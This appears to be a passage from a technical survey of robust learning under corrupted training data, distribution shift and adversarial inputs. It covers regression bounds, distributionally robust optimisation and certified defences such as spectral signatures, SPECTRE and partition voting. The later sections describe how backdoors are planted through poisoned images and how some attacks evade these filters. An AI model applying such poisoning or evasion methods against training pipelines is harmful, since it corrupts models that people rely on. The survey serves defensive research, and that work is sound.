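Both methods tolerate less corruption when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. Let κ, the condition number, be the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest, and rescale the inputs so that the largest is 1. In the direction of smallest variance, the true gradient is only 1/κ times the distance to the solution, while the robust estimate of the gradient can be off by about √ε times that distance. Gradient descent makes progress only if √ε is smaller than 1/κ, so the corrupted fraction ε must be below about 1/κ². Ignoring constants, this allows about 1% corruption for κ = 10 and only about 0.1% for κ = 30.

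Jambulapati, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Regression Revisited*, improved both methods. They accelerated robust gradient descent, so that the number of steps grows with √κ instead of κ. They also designed a new regression algorithm that, like Sever, alternates between training and filtering. Its analysis measures error by its effect on predictions, so directions in which the inputs barely vary count for less. This relaxes the condition on ε from 1/κ² to 1/κ and reduces the error from σκ√ε to σ√(κε).

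The new algorithm still needed a number of samples that grew with d². *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026) showed that for Gaussian inputs the same algorithm needs only about d/ε⁴. The filter has to work for any current error in the parameters, and the proof covers the possible errors with a grid of about eᵈ directions. The chance of failure in each direction must therefore be below about e⁻ᵈ. The earlier analysis bounded this chance by e^(−n/d), up to constants in the exponent, which requires n to be about d². The new analysis handles the components of the data parallel and perpendicular to each direction separately and gives a bound close to e⁻ⁿ, so n only has to grow linearly with d.

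The table gives prediction error as the square root of the excess squared error, and omits constants and logarithmic factors in the sample sizes. The last row shows an earlier algorithm by Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart (2019), which runs in polynomial time but is slower than the others.

| Method | Samples | Error | Error at ε = 0.001, κ = 10 | Limit on ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Sever theorem | d⁵/ε² | σκ√ε | 0.32σ | 1/κ² |
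| Accelerated robust gradient descent | d/ε | σκ√ε | 0.32σ | 1/κ² |
| Jambulapati and colleagues, Sever pattern | d²/ε³ + d/ε⁴ | σ√(κε) | 0.10σ | 1/κ |
| Adil and colleagues, Gaussian inputs | d/ε⁴ | σ√(κε) | 0.10σ | 1/κ |
| Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart, Gaussian inputs | d²/ε² | σε log(1/ε) | 0.007σ | a constant |

By these formulas, the 2026 result needs less data than the one in the last row only when d exceeds 1/ε², which is 10,000 features at ε = 0.01.

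With about d² samples, a learner can avoid the dependence on κ by first estimating the inputs' covariance robustly and rescaling them so that κ is close to 1. Adil and colleagues give evidence that efficient algorithms with much less data cannot avoid this dependence. One of their results is that a statistical-query algorithm with error well below √(κε) needs either exponentially many queries or a query that takes on the order of d² samples to answer. The bound contains a factor that shrinks exponentially in 1/ε, so it is informative only when ε is at least about 1/log d, or roughly 10% for 10,000 features.

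Their other lower bound concerns tests that compute low-degree polynomials of the data, which include many methods based on eigenvectors. It suggests that when εκ is large, an efficient algorithm needs at least about min(dε²κ², ε²d²) samples to do much better than always predicting 0. For d = 10,000, ε = 0.1 and κ = 50, this is 250,000 samples before constants and logarithmic factors. No known efficient algorithm works with so few samples in this range, so the true requirement is still unknown.

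### Fewer samples than features, and clean inputs

The methods so far need at least as many samples as features. *High Dimensional Robust M-Estimation* (Liu, Li and Caramanis, 2019) covers the case where only k of the d features matter, for which about k log d samples are enough. Its algorithm takes a trimmed mean of each coordinate of the gradient, uses the result to take a step, and then sets all but the few largest parameters to zero. Errors in separate coordinates add up, as they did for the coordinate-wise median, but only over a number of coordinates proportional to k. But the fraction of corrupted data the algorithm can tolerate falls as 1/(√k log(nd)). With k = 100, n = 1,000 samples and d = 10,000 features, it can tolerate about 0.6%, ignoring constants.

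Robust regression is computationally easier when the adversary can change only the responses y, not the inputs x. Classical estimators that replace the squared loss with one that grows more slowly then run in polynomial time. But according to *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026), earlier results suggest that clean inputs do not improve the best possible error, which still contains a term of order σε.

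### Time series and dynamical systems

All of these theorems assume that the clean examples are independent. In a linear dynamical system, each state depends on the previous one through xₜ₊₁ = A\*xₜ + noise, where A\* is an unknown matrix. Estimating A\* means regressing each state on the previous one, so a single corrupted state affects two examples, as the output in one and the input in the other. The probability bounds that justify filtering also no longer hold, because the states are dependent.

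A learner that has many independent runs of the system can treat each run as one data point. Kanakeri and Mitra (2025) used this approach to obtain a guarantee under strong contamination, where a fraction ε of the runs is corrupt. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi (2026) proved in *RobustLDS* what they believe are the first guarantees for corrupted states in a single run. Their estimator discards states with very large entries and fits A\* by least squares, with an extra correction vector for each time step. A penalty on the length of these vectors keeps most of them at zero.

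For a system with n coordinates observed over T steps, where A\* has k non-zero entries, the total error over all entries of the matrix is of order √(k/T) + √(nε), up to logarithmic factors. The second term grows with the dimension and does not shrink with more data; for n = 50 and ε = 0.02 it is 1, ignoring constants. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi expect that a better analysis could replace ε with ε² in the bound on the squared error, as in the independent case. Their adversary is weaker than Sever's because it must choose which time steps to corrupt without seeing the data, although it can then put any values there. The system must also be stable, so that the influence of past states fades.

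In simulations with 50 coordinates and up to 800 time steps, ordinary least squares did badly once the data contained outliers. At 10% corruption, the most accurate estimator alternates between fitting A\* and choosing which states to leave out, and it has no guarantee. The outliers in that comparison were drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution and placed at random times.

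## Why corrupted training data differ from shifted test inputs

Every guarantee so far concerns the learner's performance on clean data. A spam filter that learns robustly from partly corrupted mail should do well on future mail if that mail comes from the same distribution as the inliers. But the distribution may shift, for example because spammers change their wording or a company opens an office in another country. The learner then trains on clean data and is tested on a changed distribution, which is the reverse of what happens under corruption. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, describe this as a difference in timing, with contamination happening before the learner chooses a model and shift happening afterwards.

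### The cost of a small change

If the change is small and the loss is bounded, the two problems look much alike. Let P be the clean distribution and Q the changed one, with a total variation distance of at most ε between them. Let the loss ℓ lie between 0 and 1, as it does when it counts errors, and let L_P(θ) be the average loss of model θ under P. For any fixed θ,

L_Q(θ) − L_P(θ) = ∫ ℓ(θ; z)(q(z) − p(z)) dz ≤ ∫ max(q(z) − p(z), 0) dz ≤ ε.

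The first inequality holds because the loss is at most 1 where q exceeds p and at least 0 elsewhere. The last integral is the total variation distance. A shift from P to Q therefore raises the loss of a trained model by at most ε.

For corrupted training data, let θ̂ minimise the loss under Q, and let θ\* minimise it under P. The same inequality, applied twice, gives

L_P(θ̂) ≤ L_Q(θ̂) + ε ≤ L_Q(θ\*) + ε ≤ L_P(θ\*) + 2ε.

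The middle step holds because θ̂ is the best model for Q. The error can rise by up to 2ε because corruption can make a bad model look better by ε and the best model look worse by ε. With ε = 0.03 and a model that has 12% error on clean data, shift can raise the error to at most 15%, while a learner that exactly minimises its errors on corrupted data ends up with at most 18%. Both calculations ignore sampling error because they treat the learner as if it saw the whole distribution.

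### One bad point in training and one in use

Real attacks on training data can add more than 2ε to the error. Steinhardt and colleagues attacked a classifier trained on IMDB film reviews, and 3% poison added 11 percentage points to its error, although 2ε is about 6 points. The 2ε bound did not apply because the classifier minimised the hinge loss, which is unbounded, rather than the number of errors. Sampling error may also have contributed, since this dataset has more features than examples.

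An outlier can do much more damage in the training data than at test time, as the earlier regression example shows. It has 99 clean examples with x = 1 and y = 1, and one outlier with x = 10 and y = −100. Least squares on all 100 gives w = (99 − 1,000)/(99 + 100) ≈ −4.5 instead of 1, so the model is off by 5.5 on every clean input. If the learner instead trains only on the clean examples and the outlier appears at test time, the model gets that one prediction wrong and the other 99 right.

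A changed training point can affect every prediction, while a changed test input affects only its own. Robust estimators repair the damage from changed training points. Once a filter removes the outlier, w returns to 1. These estimators don't help with an outlier that arrives after training.

### Shifts that move most of the data

Robust estimators usually assume that the corrupted fraction ε is a few percent, and certainly less than a half. Natural shifts are often far larger. Vepakomma's *Robustness in train and test time* gives the example of photographs of dogs in a forest and dogs on roads. Nearly all the background pixels differ, so the distance between the two distributions is very large, and a bound based on that distance is almost uninformative.

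Shifted test inputs are a case of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the rule linking them to labels stays the same. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) cites medical models for detecting skin cancer and pneumonia that fail to generalise, often because of distribution shift.

In high dimensions, a slight change to each feature produces a large total variation distance. Suppose the inputs have 10,000 independent Gaussian features with variance 1, and a linear classifier gives each feature a weight of 0.01. At a new hospital, the mean of every feature is 0.03 higher or lower, with no pattern in the signs. The means of the two distributions are then 3 units apart and the total variation distance is 0.87, so the bound allows the error to rise by up to 87 percentage points. But the changes largely cancel in the classifier's score, which typically moves by about 0.03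 standard deviations, so the error hardly changes.

In experiments, different models' accuracy on shifted data is often close to a linear function of their accuracy on the original data. Vepakomma reports this pattern between CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and a newer version of it, and even between photographs and drawings of the same subjects. The pattern helps predict how a model will do after a natural shift, but it has only been observed, and no bound on the distance between the distributions explains it.

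### Optimism and pessimism

An adversary that corrupts training data must choose its corrupted points before the learning algorithm runs, even if it knows the algorithm, so the learner can examine those points. When test inputs shift, the learner has already chosen a model, and the test distribution can be the worst one for that model.

Blanchet and colleagues argue that this order justifies optimism about corrupted data and pessimism about future data. An optimistic learner considers a set 𝓡 of clean distributions that could lie behind the corrupted data, and picks the one that some model fits best:

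min over θ of min over R in 𝓡 of L_R(θ).

A pessimistic learner considers a set 𝓑 of distributions that the model might meet, and prepares for the worst of them:

min over θ of max over R in 𝓑 of L_R(θ).

This pessimistic approach is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace its roots to statistics, operations research and control theory.

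The two approaches can move an estimate in opposite directions on the same data. Suppose nine numbers equal 0 and one equals 100, and we summarise them by the value with the smallest average squared distance to them. For all ten numbers, that value is the mean, 10. An optimist who may delete one number deletes the 100 and answers 0. A pessimist lets an opponent delete one number instead. The opponent deletes a 0 because that leaves the highest loss, and the pessimist answers 11.1. If the opponent may keep any two of the ten numbers, the pessimist answers 50.

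If the 100 is a typing error, 0 is the right summary, but if it represents people who could make up half of a future population, 50 limits the worst loss. The pessimist's objective in this example is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst-fitted share of the data. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, call training on CVaR the opposite of robust estimation.

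The optimistic approach needs a sensible set 𝓡 of candidate distributions, because otherwise it could discount data that don't fit. Blanchet and colleagues use earlier work on resilience to show that if 𝓡 contains only resilient distributions close to the data, the optimistic estimate of a sub-Gaussian mean reaches the best possible error rate. However, the optimistic problem is typically non-convex, while DRO, the pessimistic approach, often reduces to a standard method such as ridge regression.

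### Groups smaller than ε

Protecting a model against corrupted training data can make it more vulnerable to shifted test inputs. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patient records, 980 from adults and 20 from children. A high level of some substance in the blood is associated with illness in the adults but with good health in the children. A model that takes age into account can fit both patterns.

A defence designed for 3% corruption might discard the 30 records that fit worst with the rest, including all 20 from children. The model then applies the adult rule to everyone. This helps if an adversary has reversed the labels on the children's records, but not if those records are genuine.

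| Children's records | Training | Error with 2% children | Error with 40% children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | keeps them | 0% | 0% |
| Genuine | discards them | 2% | 40% |
| Labels reversed | keeps them | 2% | 40% |
| Labels reversed | discards them | 0% | 0% |

The training set is identical in all four rows, so no algorithm can determine from it which case applies. While children make up 2% of patients, either choice adds at most 2 percentage points of error, well within the 2ε bound. At a children's clinic, the wrong choice could be disastrous. In general, a model with overall error e may have an error as high as e/g in a group that makes up a share g of the data, and the group's errors add more to the overall error if its share grows.

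When the loss is unbounded, a group making up 2% of the data could lie far enough away to move the mean by any amount, so an estimator with bounded error under 3% corruption has to discount it. A guarantee against any ε fraction of outliers therefore requires ignoring genuine groups smaller than ε when they differ enough from the rest.

Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, measured this conflict on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that a model has to classify as blond or not blond. Blond men are the smallest group. The researchers poisoned 1% of the training set with a backdoor, a planted trigger that causes errors when the model is used, then applied EPIc, a defence that removes images with isolated gradients. The attack succeeded only 0.1% of the time, but the lowest accuracy for any group was 41%. When the researchers stopped EPIc from removing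 images of the smallest group, the lowest group accuracy was 55%. Overall accuracy was 94% in both cases, so it would not have revealed the harm.

Conversely, methods that protect small groups can amplify poisoned examples. Just Train Twice trains one model, gives extra weight to the examples it misclassifies, and trains again. On CelebA it gave extra weight to 97% of the images of blond men, but also to 99.9% of the poisoned images. The backdoor then worked 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the experimenters kept the poison out of the reweighted set.

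Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, a cut-off on the loss cannot separate poison from a genuine minority. An attacker can reverse the labels of examples from the group the model finds easiest. Because the model is so confident about the correct labels, it fits these examples worse than any genuine group. In their experiments, combining the two kinds of method did not resolve the conflict. They suggest that a small trusted dataset with enough examples from every group might help, though collecting one can be difficult.

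Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, tried to separate outliers from small groups by how badly the model fits them. Their method discards the share ε of examples with the highest loss, then applies DRO to the rest, for instance by minimising the average loss on the worst-fitted share α (CVaR). On CelebA, with 16 overlapping groups, accuracy on the worst group was 54% with ordinary training, 66% with CVaR and 72% with DORO. These figures depend on settings chosen using a validation set with group labels.

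Accuracy on the worst group was highest at ε = 0.5% and fell when the method discarded more. Zhai and colleagues conjecture that about 0.5% of the dataset is noise. Another possible reason is that the smallest group makes up only about 0.8% of the data, so a larger ε could remove much of it. Their theorem also gives a weaker guarantee when the smallest group is smaller. It bounds the worst group's loss by the larger of three times the loss that the method minimises and (3σ/α)√(ε/(1 − ε)), where σ² bounds the average squared loss and α is the size of the smallest group. For σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the second quantity is about 3 when α is 10% and about 30 when α is 1%. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) addresses the same combination of shift and outliers in models that predict the time until an event.

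### Small changes to every input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model err. In the hospital example with 10,000 features, an adversary could change each feature by 0.03 standard deviations, as the natural shift did, but always in the direction that raises the score. The score would move by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3 standard deviations instead of 0.03. If the adversary alters every input this way, the total variation distance is 0.87, the same as for the natural shift, so this distance does not show whether a shift is harmful.

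To measure a model's resistance to such changes, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the robust risk. This is the average over clean examples (x, y) of the highest loss that an adversary can cause by moving x within a set distance r:

E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y)].

Adversarial training tries to minimise this quantity by training on the altered inputs.

The course notes from the University of Washington distinguish constrained corruption, which may alter every point but only in a restricted way, from gross corruption of a fraction of the points. A Wasserstein or transport distance suits constrained corruption because it measures how far the data move. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. The Wasserstein-∞ distance uses the maximum distance moved instead of the average. When every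 point moves by 0.1, both Wasserstein distances are at most 0.1, while the total variation distance can be as high as 1. When 1% of the points move by 1,000, the total variation distance is at most 0.01, but the Wasserstein-1 distance can be 10.

Constrained corruption can also affect training data. If an adversary can move each training point by at most 0.1, it can move the mean by at most 0.1. It achieves this by moving every point by 0.1 in the same direction. The points then keep their positions relative to one another, so a filter cannot detect the shift, and having the data does not help the learner.

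For many linear models, protection against a Wasserstein-1 shift is the same as a penalty on large weights. Suppose the loss changes by at most ζ per unit change in w·x. Moving an input by a distance t changes w·x by at most t‖w‖, and therefore the loss by at most ζt‖w‖. If the inputs move by at most ρ on average, the average loss is at most

L_P(w) + ρζ‖w‖.

For the hinge loss, logistic loss and absolute error, this is exactly the worst case. With the hinge loss, ρ = 0.1 and ‖w‖ = 2, the shift can add at most 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 to the loss.

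A heavier penalty on large weights can also make poisoned data more harmful, as Koh and colleagues found with the Enron emails.

### Adversarial training as a defence against poisoning

One method can handle both corrupted training data and shifted test inputs when the corruption and the shift are of the same kind. Awasthi, Balakrishnan and Vijayaraghavan (2022), in *Understanding Simultaneous Train and Test Robustness*, prove this for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. They assume that the corrupted training distribution Q is within r₁ of P and the test distribution is within r₂ of P.

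1. The test distribution is then within r₁ + r₂ of Q.
2. The learner therefore chooses the model with the lowest worst-case loss over all distributions within r₁ + r₂ of Q.
3. All these distributions lie within 2r₁ + r₂ of P, so the result is no worse than the best worst-case loss at that wider radius around P.

If the adversary can move every training input and every test input by up to 0.1, the learner should train against changes of up to 0.2. Its worst-case loss on the test inputs will then be at most the lowest loss any learner could guarantee on clean data against changes of up to 0.3.

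Adversarial training can thus defend against poison that consists of slightly altered inputs, but not against a distant outlier. In the earlier Gaussian example, the class centres were 6 units apart and a poisoned example could lie 94 units beyond the wrong centre. The learner would need a radius above 94 to cover that example, but no classifier could do well even at a radius just over 3, because an adversary could then move a typical input from either class across the midpoint. More generally, *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that adversarial training may leave a backdoor in place and that outlier removal does not certify a model's predictions around any particular input.

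Awasthi and colleagues ignore sampling error and computing time in their proof. They also give efficient algorithms for linear classifiers with Gaussian inputs, including one that handles training data with both small changes throughout and a fraction of outliers. They do not expect the converse of the theorem to hold, because resistance to changed test inputs is harder to achieve than resistance to corrupted training data.

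### Outliers in training and a Wasserstein shift in use

*Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport* (2021) defines a distance that allows for both kinds of change. It is the smallest Wasserstein distance achievable by deleting up to a share ε of each of two distributions and rescaling the rest. If two distributions are identical except that 1% of the data in one lies 1,000 units away, their Wasserstein-1 distance is about 10, but the new distance is 0 for ε = 0.01.

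*Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (2023) trains a model to perform well on any distribution close to the corrupted data in this sense, subject to limits on the clean distribution's moments. Its bounds on the excess loss separate the contribution of the outliers from that of the small changes.

Li and colleagues object that this formulation is better suited to outliers in the test data. They prove that the method becomes a variant of CVaR as the permitted Wasserstein shift shrinks to zero. It then gives the most weight to the examples that fit worst, which in a corrupted training set may well be the outliers. They also note that its error bounds can grow with the dimension.

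Their own model treats corruption in training and shift at test time separately. An adversary corrupts a share ε of the training data under strong contamination, and the distribution of test inputs then shifts by a Wasserstein-1 distance of at most ρ from the clean distribution. For a linear model with a suitable convex loss, the learner can account for the shift by adding the penalty ρζ‖w‖ to the loss, which leaves an ordinary training problem with outliers.

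The algorithm solves this problem in small steps. At each step it multiplies each input by a bounded number and uses a robust mean estimator to estimate the mean of the results. Stable inliers remain stable after this multiplication, so the same set of inliers works at every step. The existence of such a set follows here from the form of the loss, whereas Sever's theorem had to assume it. With about d/ε samples, the error in the worst-case loss is of order σζ‖w\*‖√ε, where σ² bounds the variance of the inputs and w\* is the best parameter vector. For σ = ζ = 1, ‖w\*‖ = 2 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.2 before constants. The result does not cover squared loss, because even a tiny Wasserstein-1 shift can make the average squared loss infinite.

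### Removing outliers from the test inputs

A learner that collects a batch of unlabelled test inputs before predicting can examine them much as it would examine corrupted training data. No learner can handle an arbitrary shift if it must always answer, but it may be allowed to abstain. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* lets the learner reject the whole batch unless the training and test inputs pass a check. Early algorithms for this could reject a batch after even a tiny shift.

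Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, adapted outlier removal to this setting. Their algorithm searches for a low-degree polynomial p whose square is much larger on average over the test inputs than over the training distribution. It then marks the region where p² is very large, since nearly all the test inputs there must be outliers, and repeats the search on what remains. The filter for the mean does the same with a linear function of the data. That filter needs a majority of inliers, but Goel and colleagues' algorithm works for any share of outliers because it can compare the test inputs with clean training inputs.

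The resulting classifier abstains on the marked regions. If some rule in the class studied labels both distributions correctly, the classifier answers wrongly on at most a fraction ε of test inputs and abstains on at most a fraction equal to the total variation distance plus ε. For the harmless shift between hospitals, where the distance is 0.87 and ε = 0.01, this bound permits abstention on 88% of patients, so the guarantee of few wrong answers doesn't ensure many useful ones. When the training inputs are Gaussian and a linear boundary separates the classes, the running time is d^O(log(1/ε)). Earlier algorithms for this type of abstention took time exponential in a power of d.

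Goel and colleagues also give a version that accepts or rejects whole batches and tolerates a total variation shift of order ε. For training data corrupted by nasty noise at a rate of order ε, their algorithms use the same techniques to reach error ε for several classes of rules, including linear boundaries with Gaussian inputs, where an earlier method guaranteed only √ε.

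## Neural networks and language models: what the guarantees leave uncovered

Most guarantees for trained models assume a convex loss, which neural networks do not have. The 2017 certificate for linear classifiers therefore does not apply to them, and Sever's theorem guarantees only a critical point, which may be a poor model.

The guarantees also assume a fixed feature space in which the clean data are well behaved, for instance with bounded variance in every direction. A linear classifier usually has features chosen before training, but a deep network learns its features from the training set, so the adversary influences the space in which a filter would look for outliers.

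The guarantees also assume that average performance on clean data is the right measure. An attacker who wants a model to fail only on certain inputs can leave that average almost unchanged.

### Backdoors and average error

A backdoor is behaviour, planted through training data, that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small mark on an image. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) planted backdoors in networks that classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of 5,000 training images each. In many runs, 250 poisoned images, or 0.5% of the training set, were enough to make the network assign about 90% of images with the trigger to the class the attacker had chosen. The network still classified 92–93% of ordinary test images correctly, as a clean network does.

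A bound on average clean error cannot rule out a backdoor with a rare trigger. Let A be the set of inputs that contain the trigger, and let p be the probability of A under the clean distribution. If two classifiers agree on every input outside A, their error rates differ by at most p. Suppose that p is one in a million and that a clean classifier has an error of 7.5%. A backdoored classifier that agrees with it outside A then has an error of at most 7.5001%. A clean test set of 10,000 images has about a 1% chance of containing at least one triggered image.

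An error bound would have to be below p to rule out the backdoor. The earlier bound for a learner that minimises its errors on corrupted data allows 2ε of extra error, which is 1% at ε = 0.005, or ten thousand times p. The attacker supplies the triggered inputs once the model is in use, so a backdoor attack combines corrupted training data with a shift in the test inputs that the attacker has prepared for.

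Tran and colleagues also tried robust optimisation techniques related to Sever, but could not reliably detect the poisoned images with them. A likely reason is that a large network fits nearly all its training examples, including the poisoned ones, so the gradients are close to zero for clean and poisoned examples alike. This leaves little difference for Sever to detect.

### Spectral signatures

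Covariance-based filtering can still work if the defender applies it to the features the network has learned. Training strengthens features that predict the label, and in the poisoned training set the trigger strongly predicts the attacker's label. In a late layer of the network, the poisoned images may therefore form a group away from the clean images of the same class. Tran and colleagues call the resulting excess variance a spectral signature and use it to find the poisoned images.

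1. Train a network on the whole training set.
2. For each class, record the activations of a late layer (the numbers it computes) for every training image with that label, and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction in which these activations vary most, and score each image by its squared projection onto that direction.
4. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the presumed number of poisoned images.
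5. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

Steps 2 to 4 are one round of the filter for means, with activations as the data points. Suppose the clean and the poisoned activations each have variance at most σ² in every direction, and poison makes up a share ε of the class. Tran and colleagues proved that if the means of the two groups are at least σ√(6/ε) apart, the top direction separates the groups, except for a share of less than ε of each. The required distance grows as the share of poison falls, from about 11σ at ε = 5% to about 24σ at ε = 1%.

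The signal was too weak to detect in the pixels, but in the activations, poisoned pictures of cars raised the top singular value for the cat class from 1,017 to 1,884. In most of the CIFAR-10 runs, a single removal step left at most 10 of the 250 or 500 poisoned images. In the worst run, 57 of 250 remained, but retraining still reduced the attack's success rate from 74% to 2%. The method also worked after the experimenters merged cats and dogs into one class, which made the clean images more varied.

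Other attacks soon defeated the defence in *Spectral Signatures*, which required a clear separation between poisoned and clean images. In the tests reported in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the activations of the two groups barely differed. Of 800 images in the class under attack, 100 were poisoned. The experimenters applied the defence directly to that class and allowed it to flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes it found no poisoned images, and in the best case it found about half.

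### SPECTRE

The spectral method can also fail against a simple attack that uses little poison. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, found that one backdoor on CIFAR-10 began to work at about 64 poisoned images, while the spectral filter failed until there were more than about 256. With 125 poisoned images and no defence, the attack succeeded on 63% of triggered test images. In this range, filtering helped the attacker because it removed clean images.

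The filter fails here because the clean data vary much more in some directions than in others, which can also defeat Sever. For example, suppose the clean data have variance 100 along one axis and 1 along another, and 2.5% of the images are poisoned and lie 15 units away along the second axis. The poison raises the variance along the second axis to about 6.5, but the direction of greatest variance is still the first axis. If the defender knew the clean covariance, it could rescale the data so that the clean variance was 1 along both axes. The second axis would then have the greatest variance, about 6.5 compared with about 1 along the first.

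This rescaling is called whitening. SPECTRE estimates the clean mean and covariance with the robust algorithms of Diakonikolas and colleagues, because whitening with the ordinary covariance of all the data, poison included, would give every direction a variance of exactly 1, and no direction would stand out. It then scores the whitened points with the quantum entropy method of Dong, Hopkins and Li, which combines many directions. In a harder variant of the attack with 250 poisoned images, this score left 30 of them in the training set, compared with 69 for a score based on length alone and 97 for a score based only on the top direction.

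Robust covariance estimation needs far more data than a class of images provides. The theorem requires on the order of d²/ε² samples, where d is the number of network activations per image. Here d is 4,096, so d² alone exceeds 16 million, while the class has about 5,000 images. SPECTRE therefore first projects the activations onto a small number of leading directions. Keeping too few may lose the direction that separates the poison, while keeping too many includes directions in which the clean data have heavy tails, which distort the robust estimate. Hayase and colleagues choose the number automatically and report that fixing it at a moderate value of 60 can fail completely.

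In its original experiments, SPECTRE removed the backdoor completely whenever the benchmark attacks worked. Its results against later attacks were mixed. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) covers attacks on methods that compress a large training set into a few synthetic images. There, SPECTRE separated clean from poisoned examples on a dataset of house numbers but not on CIFAR-10, and its detection accuracy on STL10 never exceeded 50%.

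Neither method gives a defender a guarantee for a particular dataset. Tran and colleagues' theorem depends on the distance between the clean and the poisoned activations, which a defender cannot measure without knowing which images are poisoned.

### Forty votes to nine

Another approach limits the effect of poisoned examples without trying to identify them. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training set into k separate parts, train one model on each, and combine the models' predictions by vote. Each training example belongs to exactly one part, so inserting or deleting one can change at most one vote.

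Suppose 49 models vote on an image, 40 for "cat" and 9 for "dog". A poisoned point can at worst move one vote from "cat" to "dog", which reduces the lead by two. After 15 poisoned points, the vote is still at least 25 to 24 for "cat". A sixteenth could reverse it. In general, an attacker cannot change the answer by inserting or deleting up to

ρ = ⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2⌋

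examples, with a small correction for how the ensemble breaks ties. Replacing an example counts as one deletion and one insertion, which may affect two models. The vote of 40 to 9 is therefore safe against 15 added points but only 7 replaced ones.

The proof does not require convexity or any assumption about the clean distribution, the features or the type of model. But each example's part must depend only on that example, because otherwise inserting one example could move others to different parts. Levine and Feizi therefore assign each image by the sum of its pixel values. Training must also be deterministic, so they sort the images and fix the random seeds.

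Unlike the 2017 certificate for linear classifiers, this certificate can be used on a suspect training set, because the theorem applies to any two training sets that differ by at most ρ examples. If models trained on the suspect data vote 40 to 9 and the attacker inserted at most 15 points, models trained on the clean data would have given the same answer.

The guarantee holds for each input separately, so it can cover a triggered image. The defender counts the votes on that image with the trigger present. But the certificate only shows that the answer is the same as it would be with clean training data, and that answer could be wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that protection against backdoors assumes the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data.

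The main drawback is lower accuracy. The last column of the table shows how many images can be inserted or deleted with the ensemble still certified to classify half of the test images correctly.

| Dataset | Training images | Models | Accuracy on clean data | Changes tolerated for half of test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
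| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

With k models, the certificate cannot exceed k/2, so a larger k raises this limit. But each model then learns from fewer examples and makes more mistakes, which narrows the winning margins. On CIFAR-10 with 50 models, each model trains on only 1,000 images and is right 56% of the time. The vote raises this to 70%, still far below the 92–93% that Tran and colleagues obtained from a single network trained on all the data. The nine tolerated images make up 0.018% of the training set.

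Training many models takes less computation than it might seem, because each is trained on little data. The 50 CIFAR-10 models took about 75 minutes in total to train on one graphics processor, but every prediction requires running all 50.

The results are much better if the attacker can change labels but not images. Each model can then learn features from all the images without their labels, and use only the labels in its own part of the training data. With 1,000 models, Levine and Feizi reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certified half the test images against 392 changed labels.

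### Refinements and the newest certificates

The certificate for separate parts assumes that every poisoned point moves a vote from the winner to the runner-up. Some of the affected models may already vote for the runner-up, so the attacker gains nothing from them. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, exploit this by using each example to train several models.

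In one setting for CIFAR-10, the defender splits the data into 1,600 parts and trains 1,600 models, each on 32 parts. Each model sees about a fiftieth of the data, and each example reaches 32 models. If 20 of these 32 vote "cat" and 12 vote "dog", one poisoned point can reduce the lead of "cat" over "dog" by at most 40 votes, two for each "cat" vote that switches to "dog". Without knowing how the 32 models vote, the defender would have to assume a loss of 64.

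For attacks of up to 10 images, this raised the share of test images certified as correct from 46.4% to 50.3%. Accuracy on clean data stayed at about 70%, but the method required training and running 32 times as many models. The largest improvements on MNIST and the traffic signs were 3.1 and 4.8 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues also compared this guarantee for individual inputs with a guarantee for average accuracy. An attacker with one poisoned point may be able to change either of two correct predictions but not both. Neither prediction is then certified, but average accuracy on the two is still at least 50%. With the original method and 50 models on CIFAR-10, 67.9% of test images were individually certified against one poisoned point, while accuracy over the whole test set was guaranteed to be at least 68.8%. The difference matters less to a defender worried about backdoors, who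 needs the individual guarantee anyway.

According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), voting may already be close to the best possible strategy. The conjecture is that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, a training set of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. For a task that takes 1,000 examples to learn, a training set of 50,000 would tolerate on the order of 50 poisoned examples. Dividing the data into N/n parts gives each model just enough to learn from, and the models' vote then tolerates on the order of N/n poisoned examples. If the conjecture is true, large improvements have to come from models that learn from less data.

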